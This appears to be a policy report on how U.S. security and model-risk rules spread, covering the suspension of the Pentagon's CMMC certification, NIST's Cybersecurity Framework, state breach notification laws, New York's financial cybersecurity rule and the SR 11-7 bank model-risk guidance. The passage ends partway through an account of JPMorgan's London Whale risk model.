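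Self-reported scores can be far from the truth. MORSE Corp gave itself 104 in January 2021, but an outside assessor scored it at −142 in July 2022. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The defence firm Logzone submitted a nearly perfect score that a Pentagon audit found wildly inaccurate, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026).

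The government pursues such cases under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money. A company that knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The government does not have to show that anyone stole data. Hive Systems, which sells compliance services, draws that lesson from the MORSE and Georgia Tech settlements in its *Update on the CMMC Pause*.

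| Defendant | Settlement | Amount | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance in Pentagon and NASA contracts |
| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | It lacked required controls on 15 contracts |
| MORSE Corp | March 2025 | $4.6 million | It left an inflated score uncorrected |
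| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon did defence work on a non-compliant internal system |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | It lacked required controls and submitted a false score |
| Logzone | June 2026 | About $500,000 | It submitted a nearly perfect score that was false |

These six settlements total less than $25 million over four years. False Claims Act settlements and judgments of all kinds, most of them unrelated to computers, exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025 alone. A lawsuit can seriously hurt a small company, but the chance of one is low, and many cases depend on a whistleblower. The settlements are also weak evidence about the average contractor, because auditors and insiders tend to bring forward the worst cases.

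### CMMC and its suspension

CMMC was supposed to replace trust with inspection. Congress ordered a framework of this kind in its defence bill for the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon launched CMMC in 2020, then simplified it after contractors complained about its cost and complexity. The version it completed in 2024 has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. A firm checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
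- **Level 2** covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A firm must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and either the firm or an outside assessor checks this every three years.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical unclassified data. It adds 24 requirements from another NIST publication, and government assessors do the checking.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second phase, planned for 10 November 2026, would have required many firms at Level 2 to pass an outside assessment to win a contract. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and everything planned after it.

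Davies and Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, gave cost as their main reason. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said compliance costs drove innovative companies out of defence work. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that Davies also wrote that the programme was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly.

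The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives a shortage of assessors as another reason. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that officials compared more than 100,000 firms needing assessment with around 100 approved assessors. The officials were probably counting assessment organisations, because GAO found 92 organisations and 633 certified individuals in December 2025. Even divided among those individuals, the work would have come to about 158 firms each, or one a week for three years. But the comparison exaggerates the shortage in November, because firms would have needed assessment only as they bid for covered contracts, and the Pentagon did not plan to apply CMMC to all such contracts until November 2028. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for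 a shortage, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

The suspension changed who checks the security controls, but the controls remain in force. Contractors must still follow SP 800-171, report incidents within 72 hours, post their scores and have a senior official affirm compliance every year. The government can still assess selected firms itself. According to its CMMC page, the Pentagon can require only self-assessments for now, though Fuentes and colleagues thought it could also keep requiring outside assessments at its discretion. Contracting officers must remove the suspended terms from open solicitations and existing contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). A contractor remains bound by those terms until its contract is formally changed.

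### Small firms' costs and the case for checking

Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defence industry. The figures most often cited on their behalf come from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which puts the cost of compliance at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Washington Technology wrongly describes the larger figure as the price of the assessment. The Pentagon estimates that an initial Level 2 assessment costs a small company about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that goes to the assessors, and the rest covers the firm's own preparation and time. CSIS explains that the Pentagon left out the cost of the security controls because contractors have been required to have them since 2017.

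By the SBA's figures, replacing outside assessment with self-assessment saves a comparable firm about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total cost. The firm must still pay the other two-thirds to comply with the rules. The suspension therefore gives the most relief to firms that were already compliant and would have paid only for the inspection, and to noncompliant firms that can now hope to avoid inspection.

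Newcomers have the strongest complaint about cost. A company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can bid, while an established supplier already has a compliant network. A newcomer that wins a fixed-price contract has to recover the money through its price. CSIS proposes ten-year loans, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already help firms with the cost.

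Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against relaxing the standard in an August 2026 article, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, accepted that the programme could drop duplicate paperwork and interpret its requirements more consistently. David Berteau, a former head of a government contractors' trade association, told Washington Technology, "In 10 years, we haven't made any progress". He has a point about inspection, but he overlooks the scores and annual affirmations, which give prosecutors a specific statement to test in court. Fuentes and colleagues think the pause may even increase contractors' legal risk, because a firm without an outside assessment has less evidence that it acted in good faith.

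The evidence favours some form of outside checking. Contractors were assessing themselves when the inspector general found violations at all ten research contractors, and when MORSE's score was 246 points too high. The evidence does not show that every small supplier needs a full inspection every three years. The Pentagon could, for example, inspect a random sample each year and concentrate on the firms with the most sensitive data.

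A task force had 60 days to review the programme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) lists officials from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the SBA and the White House among the task force's members. The SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced seven questions that the Pentagon put to industry, including which controls cost the most and improve security the least. In September Davies reported more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause and some reform.

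Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, summarising Federal News Network reporting, gives the total in internal Pentagon summaries as 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments. Many described other costs, such as software licences, specialised systems, documentation and working out which data they had to protect. Most of these other costs come from SP 800-171 and the Pentagon's inconsistent labelling of its documents, so cancelling the assessments would not remove them.

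The task force has since set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). They include clearer labelling, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. As of 30 October, these were only options, and the Pentagon had not set a new date.

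### NIST's controls and the Pentagon's compulsion

The military wrote the Orange Book itself and tested products against it, but the controls in SP 800-171 came from NIST, the civilian standards body, and the military required contractors to follow them. The first version of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme had 130 practices at its middle level, 20 more than SP 800-171, but the Pentagon dropped the extra ones when it simplified the scheme. A contractor that learned security entirely from Pentagon contracts would still mostly be doing what NIST recommends.

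The Pentagon decides which edition of NIST's work its contractors must follow. NIST replaced Revision 2 of SP 800-171 with Revision 3 in May 2024, but the Pentagon still enforces Revision 2, so contractors have good reason to follow the older edition. Moving to Revision 3 is another of the task force's options. Similarly, a buyer of AI could write version 1.0 of the AI RMF into its contracts and keep it there long after NIST finishes the revision.

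Civilian agencies may soon require their contractors to follow similar rules. In June 2026 the council that writes the government's general purchasing rules updated a proposal to protect controlled unclassified information under all federal contracts, with requirements based on SP 800-171. If the council adopts it as drafted, a laboratory that handles such information for the Department of Energy but has never worked for the military will have to meet much the same requirements as a military contractor.

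## How did a voluntary framework and state laws shape cybersecurity elsewhere?

Outside defence work, few companies had contracts requiring them to follow NIST's security controls. Many still came to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from 2014, because federal agencies, regulators and customers adopted it as a common reference. Binding rules came mostly from the states. Every other state copied California's data breach law, and New York's security rules for financial firms became the model for a federal rule.

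### How NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013, after a cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate, President Obama ordered NIST to lead the development of a framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water systems. In slides explaining why it was chosen, NIST listed its lack of regulatory power first. That probably helped, because companies could discuss their weaknesses at NIST workshops without revealing them to an agency that could fine them. According to a Federal Register notice (2014), NIST drew on a public request for information, a series of open workshops and a 45-day comment period. It published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

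Version 1.0 sorted security work into five functions:

- **Identify:** know which devices, data and suppliers the organisation depends on.
- **Protect:** limit access, train staff and secure data.
- **Detect:** notice attacks and other unusual activity.
- **Respond:** contain an incident and tell those who need to know.
- **Recover:** restore systems and learn from what happened.

Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2024, added a sixth function, Govern, which covers policy, responsibility and oversight. Under the original five, NIST listed 98 short outcomes, such as having an inventory of devices. It matched each outcome to parts of existing standards, including its own SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, so a company that already followed one of those standards could adopt the framework without starting again. The company would describe its current practices, choose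 the outcomes it wanted and plan how to close the gap. The framework had no pass mark. NIST later gave the AI RMF much the same layout.

### How a voluntary text gained force

A 2017 executive order made the framework mandatory for federal agencies, as Help Net Security's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* notes. Federal security staff and their consultants then had to learn the framework's terms.

NIST designed the framework for regulators and customers as well as for the organisations that would follow it. In 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services published a table matching its security rule for health data to the framework, and the bank regulators had already done the same for their assessment tool. These tables let a hospital or a bank use the same work for both the framework and its regulator's requirements, though the framework remained voluntary. Financial firms had the most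 to gain because they often answer to several regulators. In 2018 their trade groups condensed more than 2,000 regulatory provisions into fewer than 300 questions, arranged largely by the framework's functions.

The law firm Venable (2017) wrote that many private commercial agreements already included NIST's standards. Insurers have tended to ask about individual controls rather than the whole framework, and a company that answers incorrectly can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

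### Weak figures on adoption

Nobody has a reliable count of the American organisations that use the framework. In 2016, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* cited the best-known figure, 30 per cent, from the research company Gartner, along with a forecast of 50 per cent by 2020. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* reported 29 per cent that year, from a survey done for Tenable, a security vendor. The survey covered 338 IT and security professionals, according to SC Magazine's *10% of large companies do not use any cybersecurity framework*, so it probably missed organisations too small to employ such people. Also, 44 per cent of the organisations used more than one framework, so some of those counted as users may have relied mainly on another.

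Company filings provide a longer series. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, examined the filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and counted those that disclosed that they align with a NIST framework or standard. The figures for even years come from EY's previous edition, which may have covered slightly different companies.

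| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosing alignment with NIST | 1% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 14% | 22% | 47% | 64% |

The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, but actual use of the framework probably didn't. The directors' association NACD points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission's new disclosure rules took effect in December 2023. Companies then had to describe how they managed cyber risk, and naming a well-known framework was an easy way to do it. Smaller companies name the framework less often. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, reviewed more than 2,000 annual reports and found it in 29 per cent of them, more than any other framework.

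The government has had trouble measuring adoption too. In 2018 GAO found that none of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had measured it. GAO reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) that the agencies had measured it for three of the 16 sectors and had taken no steps to do so for nine. Companies don't have to answer the agencies' questions, so the agencies depend on surveys and industry groups, according to Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022).

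The best of this evidence on actual practice comes from water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency found that 146 of them had increased their use of the recommended controls by about 32 per cent. However, these utilities had asked for an assessment, and they are a small fraction of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. It is fairly certain that American companies cite NIST's framework more than any other, but it is unknown how many of them carry it out.

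### Ohio's safe harbour

In 2018, Ohio gave companies a legal reason to follow the framework by passing a safe harbour law for data breaches. To qualify under Chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that includes administrative, technical and physical safeguards and "reasonably conforms" to a recognised standard. The programme's required scope depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of the tools, so a dental practice can do less than a hospital chain.

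Ohio's law accepts the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171, SP 800-53, ISO's security standards and a few others. Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) explains that companies already regulated under certain federal laws, such as those on health and financial data, can rely on compliance with those laws instead. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also follow another listed framework. When NIST revises a listed text, companies have a year to comply with the new version, so NIST can in effect update Ohio's law. The Pentagon, by contrast, still holds contractors to an older edition of SP 800-171.

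In return, the company gains an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. It covers tort claims (claims for harm that don't depend on a contract) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. It doesn't stop a customer from suing for breach of contract or a federal regulator from taking action. The defence could also be difficult to prove. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that some of the standards, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a company can't just present a certificate in court.

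No court appears to have published a ruling that applies Ohio's defence, eight years after the law took effect. Many breach lawsuits end before a judge would need to consider it, because the parties settle or the plaintiffs can't show enough harm. A company that raises the defence has to let the people suing it examine its security programme. The law may still influence companies that want the defence available if they are sued, but nobody has shown how much protection it gives.

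Only a few states have followed Ohio. Utah passed a similar defence in 2021 and Iowa did so in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, and a 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's governor vetoed a safe harbour bill in 2024. Some legislatures have since tried the same approach for AI.

### California's breach notification law

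In April 2002, intruders broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 legislators, and the employees weren't told for weeks. That year the legislature passed the first state law requiring organisations to tell people when an unauthorised person had acquired their personal data. It took effect in July 2003. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind the law, later attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and the quirks of a departing senator. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes him as evidence that identity theft rates did not determine when states passed these laws.

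The law applies based on where the affected person lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify them, wherever its computers are. But it could notify only them, because it is easy to send letters to just one state. In Bradford's terms, the conduct was divisible, so California's market alone did not force companies to notify the whole country.

Publicity did more to spread breach notification laws. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. Officials in other states demanded the same notice for their residents, and ChoicePoint eventually notified about 163,000 people. Eight states' breach laws took effect that year, and 19 more followed in 2006. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and the last two states passed theirs in 2018. Congress held at least four hearings on breaches in 2005 but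 never passed a general breach law.

Romanosky and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Walker's older argument that legislators are wary of untried laws but find it hard to resist one that many other states already have. That fits the timing here and resembles the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described among organisations.

### Did the breach laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft reports that consumers had made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. They divided 2002 to 2009 into 16 half-year periods for each of the 50 states, which gave 800 observations. Their main model was, in simplified form:

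log(reports) = β × law in force + controls + state effect + period effect + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's high rate of identity theft, and the period effect removes changes common to the whole country. The controls include income, unemployment, population, other credit laws and the rate of other consumer fraud. β then measures the change in reports when a state's law took effect, compared with states whose laws did not change at that time.

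In their published article, Romanosky and colleagues estimate that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent. A working version of the study put the reduction at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent. The result depends somewhat on the data and the model. When the working version used the rate per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the fall was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. A 2008 draft, with data to 2007, found a fall of about 2 per cent, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, published by iTnews, quotes the draft's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant.

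Consumers report only some identity theft, and a new law may make them more likely to report it. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper mentions of identity theft. A harder problem is that the FTC's reports don't separate theft that began with a data breach from theft that began with, for example, a stolen wallet. The abstract describes the 6.1 per cent as a fall in breach-related theft, but the model measures the fall in all reported theft. If breaches caused 35 per cent of that theft, the upper figure in the abstract, the laws would have had to reduce breach-related theft by about 17 per cent to produce the overall fall. That is a large effect for laws that mainly required letters, many of which people ignored.

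In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) reanalysed the FTC data using about twenty years of reports and a different method. He compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that had not yet passed one and whose earlier trends were similar. He estimated a fall of 5.55 per cent under the basic laws, close to the earlier estimate, but particular provisions seemed to matter more.

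| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.32% |
| Notification when encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.46% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

These percentages can't be added, because states often adopted several provisions and Kesari estimated each one separately. He had to leave California out of the basic estimate because the data contain too few years before its law. He notes that national companies may have changed their practices everywhere to comply with the early states' laws. If so, part of California's effect would have occurred in states without a law, and a comparison between states would miss it.

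*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. The result on breach numbers is hard to interpret, because a law that makes companies report breaches can raise the count even while security improves. The result on misuse is less affected by this problem, and it conflicts with Kesari's finding.

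Supporters of the laws expected companies to improve security for fear of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this on Home Depot, the home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. It used one bank's debit card transactions over 20 weeks to compare 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with 114 that did not. Customers near a Lowe's could easily have switched, but the study found no sign that they had. A fall of more than about 5 per cent in store visits is unlikely, although the sales estimate is too imprecise to exclude a relative fall of around 16 per cent. The study covers only one retailer over a few months, but it casts doubt on the idea that customers punish companies for breaches.

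Breach notification laws probably reduced identity theft a little, and notifying a regulator seems to have mattered more than notifying customers. States passed these laws without waiting for evidence of their effect, and at least 45 had one by the time Romanosky and colleagues published their article.

### New York's rules for financial firms

New York's financial regulator issued a much more detailed rule, 23 NYCRR 500, in March 2017. It covers anyone who operates with a licence or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Trade Commission Adopts Prescriptive Data Security Requirements*. Many national insurers and lenders need such a licence to do business in New York, so they had to comply even if they were based elsewhere.

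The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, adopted a model law that October. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Its drafters wrote that they intended compliance with New York's rule to count as compliance with the model, which spared national insurers from doing separate work for each. South Carolina enacted the model first, in 2018, and more than twenty states have followed.

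In April 2019 the FTC proposed to revise its Safeguards Rule, which covers financial companies other than banks, including mortgage brokers, payday lenders and many car dealers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021), the proposal "drew heavily" on New York's rule and the insurance model law. The FTC adopted the revision in October 2021 by three votes to two. Willkie's *FTC Establishes New Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (2021) and Paul, Weiss' *FTC Updates Safeguards Rule for Consumer Financial Information* list risk assessment, access limits and multifactor login among the shared requirements.

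| Provision | New York rule (2017) | Insurance model law (2017) | FTC rule (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Chief information security officer | Designated person or firm | "Qualified individual" |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required | Required, usually in writing |
| Multifactor login | Required for outside access to internal networks | Listed among controls to use where appropriate | Required for access to any information system |
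| Encryption | Required, with alternatives if infeasible | Listed among controls to use where appropriate | Required, with alternatives if infeasible |
| Suppliers | Written security policy | Oversight required | Contract terms and periodic assessment |
| Notice of incidents to the regulator | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Added later: within 30 days for larger breaches |

Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine Wilson, the FTC's two Republican commissioners, objected that the new rule burdened small firms and abandoned the old one's flexibility, according to JD Supra. The FTC did exempt firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from several requirements, including the written risk assessment. But a larger Idaho car dealer that arranges loans now follows security rules that New York first applied to its banks and insurers. The dealer must also put security terms in its suppliers' contracts,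 so the rule affects software firms that neither regulator licenses.

The FTC's rule may also affect other companies. In *The FTC's Strengthened Safeguards Rule*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues (2021), who are practising lawyers, predicted that the rule would influence what counts as "reasonable" data security more generally. This is plausible because many state laws require reasonable security without defining it, and a detailed federal rule is an obvious place to look for a definition.

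### Conditions for spreading without a federal mandate

In every case, it mattered that others could adopt a finished text with little effort. The FTC could point to a New York regulation that banks and insurers had already been subject to for two years, and Ohio could cite the Cybersecurity Framework instead of writing its own technical rules. The text also needed a second institution with power that its author lacked, since New York could not regulate an Idaho car dealer and NIST could not protect anyone from a lawsuit.

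National companies made it easier for other states to copy California's law. Once a retailer had a procedure for notifying Californians of a breach, complying with a similar law in another state cost relatively little, so the retailer had less reason to fight the bill. The voluntary framework depended less on a large market. It spread because it saved work for companies that dealt with several regulators and answered questions from many customers.

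Contracts can also make a state law unnecessary. In 2009 Nevada required businesses that accept payment cards to follow the card industry's security standard, but few states copied it. The card companies already imposed that standard through their contracts with merchants, so other states had little to gain from passing the same law.

The states' influence also depended on Congress not overriding their laws. A federal breach law in 2005 could have displaced California's and stopped later state laws from adding stronger provisions, such as notice to regulators. Rules apparently did not need evidence that they worked in order to spread. At least for the binding rules, it mattered more that officials could tell whether a company had complied. They can check the date and recipient of a breach letter, and an examiner can test a multifactor login. "Alignment" with the Cybersecurity Framework is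 much harder to test, which helps explain why the framework's name has spread so widely while its effect on security remains uncertain.

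## How did a bank supervisory letter on models become common practice?

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on the risk that a bank's models are wrong or that its staff misuse them. The guidance had no legal force, but large banks built whole departments to follow it, mainly because they dealt with examiners all year. Most defence contractors that scored their own security never met an inspector.

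Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It remained in effect for fifteen years, until the agencies replaced it in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new text does not cover generative AI.

### What SR 11-7 asked banks to do

The letter's 21-page attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can include an expert's opinion, but the output has to be a number. A formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is therefore a model, while a spreadsheet that adds up the day's deposits isn't, because it estimates nothing.

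The bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned checks. One person or unit keeps the list for the whole firm, which helps the bank notice, for example, that its mortgage and capital models both assume rising house prices and could fail together.

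Someone other than the developer then has to question each model. The guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. The challenge falls short if the reviewer's bonus depends on the model's launch, if the reviewer can't follow the mathematics, or if the business can ignore the reviewer's objections. A bank can show that its reviewers have influence by pointing to models it changed because of a review.

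Most of this questioning happens in validation, which has three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the theory, the data and the choice of variables, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change sharply. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change, and compares its results with those of other models. It also covers overrides, because staff who often overrule a model may be compensating for its faults. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. One form, back-testing, makes this comparison for a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

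Under the supervisory letter, banks should review every model at least once a year, although the review may simply confirm earlier work. If validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should bar the model or tightly restrict its use until somebody fixes them. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and where it fails.

The same principles cover models that a bank buys. The OCC's bulletin *Model Validation* (2000) reported that banks often found material errors when they tested vendors' models, though some bankers had assumed that a widely sold product must work. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should ask the vendor how it built the product, what its tests showed and where the product is unreliable. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can vary the inputs, compare the outputs with another model's and track its own results. The bank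 also needs a plan in case the vendor closes.

### A credit-scoring model goes through the process

Suppose a regional bank builds a model to score car loan applicants. Its developers write down the purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant will default within two years, and build the model from 40,000 of the bank's past loans. The bank's model inventory lists the same purpose and a ban on using the model for business loans.

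A validator from another department notices that the past loans went only to people the bank had approved, so the data contain little about weaker applicants. She raises and lowers each applicant's income by 5 per cent and finds that the scores barely change. She also compares the model's ranking with a credit bureau's and questions a postcode variable that could stand in for race. The developers remove the variable. The bank approves the model but allows only 1,000 loans in the lowest score band because of the gap in the data.

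Two years later the validator compares the predictions with the results. These are invented figures:

| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Likely range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 43 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 72–108 | 101 |
| Low | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 63–97 | 124 |

If the predicted rates are right and borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults should fall within the likely range about 95 per cent of the time. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since the default rate rises from 1.1 per cent in the high band to 12.4 per cent in the low one. But the low band had 44 more defaults than expected, which cost the bank about $400,000 at a loss of $9,000 each.

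The bank has to correct the predicted rates if it uses them to set interest, but not if it only uses the model's ranking to decide which applications a loan officer should read first. The validator also checks whether other lenders saw a similar rise, because borrowers tend to lose their jobs together in a recession, which makes the true range wider. If other lenders saw no rise, the gap in the data is the more likely cause.

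The head of car lending may object that a corrected model will turn away profitable customers. Under SR 11-7, the control staff should have the authority to restrict the model anyway, but they don't have to scrap it. The closing slides of the OCC's workshop *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models* described validation as "not a 'pass-fail' test".

### Why banks followed guidance that did not bind them

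In its 2000 bulletin, the OCC called the use of unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". Federal law allows regulators to order a bank to stop unsafe or unsound practices and to fine it. The guidance was not legally binding, but a bank that ignored it risked enforcement action under that law.

An examiner who found weak model validation usually recorded a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank's board and managers have to resolve. Several of these could lower the bank's supervisory rating and so put a merger at risk. The largest banks also risked their dividends, because after the financial crisis the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's capital plan for poor modelling. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan partly because of how the bank projected its revenue and losses.

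Examiners also had a good deal of discretion. In 2006 John Dugan, then head of the OCC, said that examiners should have the final judgement on a bank's use of models, according to an OCC news release (2006). Their handbook, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), followed the 2011 guidance and added about fifty pages of examination procedures and questions. Even if a bank read that the guidance wasn't binding, it could still expect its examiner to ask those questions.

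Banks responded by hiring staff to create or enlarge model risk groups, but The Arizona Banker (2016) reported that validations still failed examinations because of gaps in knowledge, limited resources and poor documentation. These failures increased demand for specialists, some of whom came from the regulators, an example of the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. Mark Levonian led the closing session of the OCC's workshop while he worked at the agency, and had become a consultant by the time he and two colleagues wrote advice for bankers in 2017.

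The agencies wrote in 2011, however, that many of the activities they described were already common in the industry. Part of what looks like obedience was the largest banks continuing their existing practices while smaller banks caught up.

### Who borrowed from it

The OCC's 2000 bulletin already included the three basic tests: independent review, comparison with other models and comparison with real events. It also called for a catalogue of models. The 2011 guidance went beyond validation to cover how banks develop, use and govern models. The Federal Reserve joined in issuing it, which extended it to the banks the Fed supervised. The OCC applied the guidance to federal savings associations from January 2012 (OCC, 2011).

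The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) is the clearest case of borrowing. It adopted the text by name, with small technical changes, generally for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) pointed out that the FDIC was already applying the guidance to its larger banks before formally adopting it.

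Banks also applied the guidance to systems that watch for money laundering, where it fitted less well. A bank that reports a suspicious transfer may never learn whether a crime took place and so have no outcome to compare with the alert. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) acknowledged that validation might have to work differently for these systems. It added that the guidance lacked the force of law and that banks should not treat it as a template. The law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. federal banking agencies issue statement and RFI on model risk management* interprets this as a reply to bankers who found the work too burdensome. In October 2025 the OCC made a similar correction, telling community banks that the guidance did not require annual validation.

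These corrections are good evidence that SR 11-7 had become a de facto default in banking, because regulators seldom need to tell firms to do less. But some of the excess probably came from examiners and consultants rather than the banks themselves.

Software companies openly built on the guidance. ValidMind, which sells tools for managing models, organized a customer guide around SR 11-7's expectations, starting with the model inventory. *SR 11-7*, from the software vendor MathWorks, says that other countries issued similar guidance, but that guidance could have developed independently.

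There is strong evidence that Britain borrowed from the American letter. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, which took effect a year later for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a poor model. The statement's definition of a model repeats most of the American one nearly word for word but allows qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so it can include a system that writes text.

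Canada's bank supervisor issued its own rule, Guideline E-23, in 2017. A broader version, published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. It also covers insurers and includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Like SR 11-7, the guideline calls for a model inventory, independent review and monitoring, but its wording is different, so direct borrowing is harder to show.

The link is weaker still for the European Union's AI Act. Its documentation and monitoring requirements for high-risk systems follow the pattern of EU product-safety law, although course slides from Digital AI Finance's *Model Risk Governance* describe the Act's structure as similar to SR 11-7's. American insurance regulators have also taken an approach close to SR 11-7's without relying on its name. In a 2023 bulletin on AI, their association asks insurers to inventory, document and test predictive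 models, and gives NIST's AI RMF as its example of an outside framework.

NIST, however, had borrowed from the bank regulators. Its Playbook, which suggests ways to carry out the AI RMF, cites SR 11-7 and recommends effective challenge. An insurer that follows NIST may therefore adopt a bank regulator's practice without knowing it. NIST is spreading a practice that the bank regulators named, much as the Pentagon spread controls that NIST had written.

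### The London Whale

Nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model for its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office, where one trader was nicknamed the London Whale, had built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

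The model calculated value at risk (VaR), the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely (at JPMorgan, about one day in twenty). In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. The new model roughly halved the reported figure and ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to the position.

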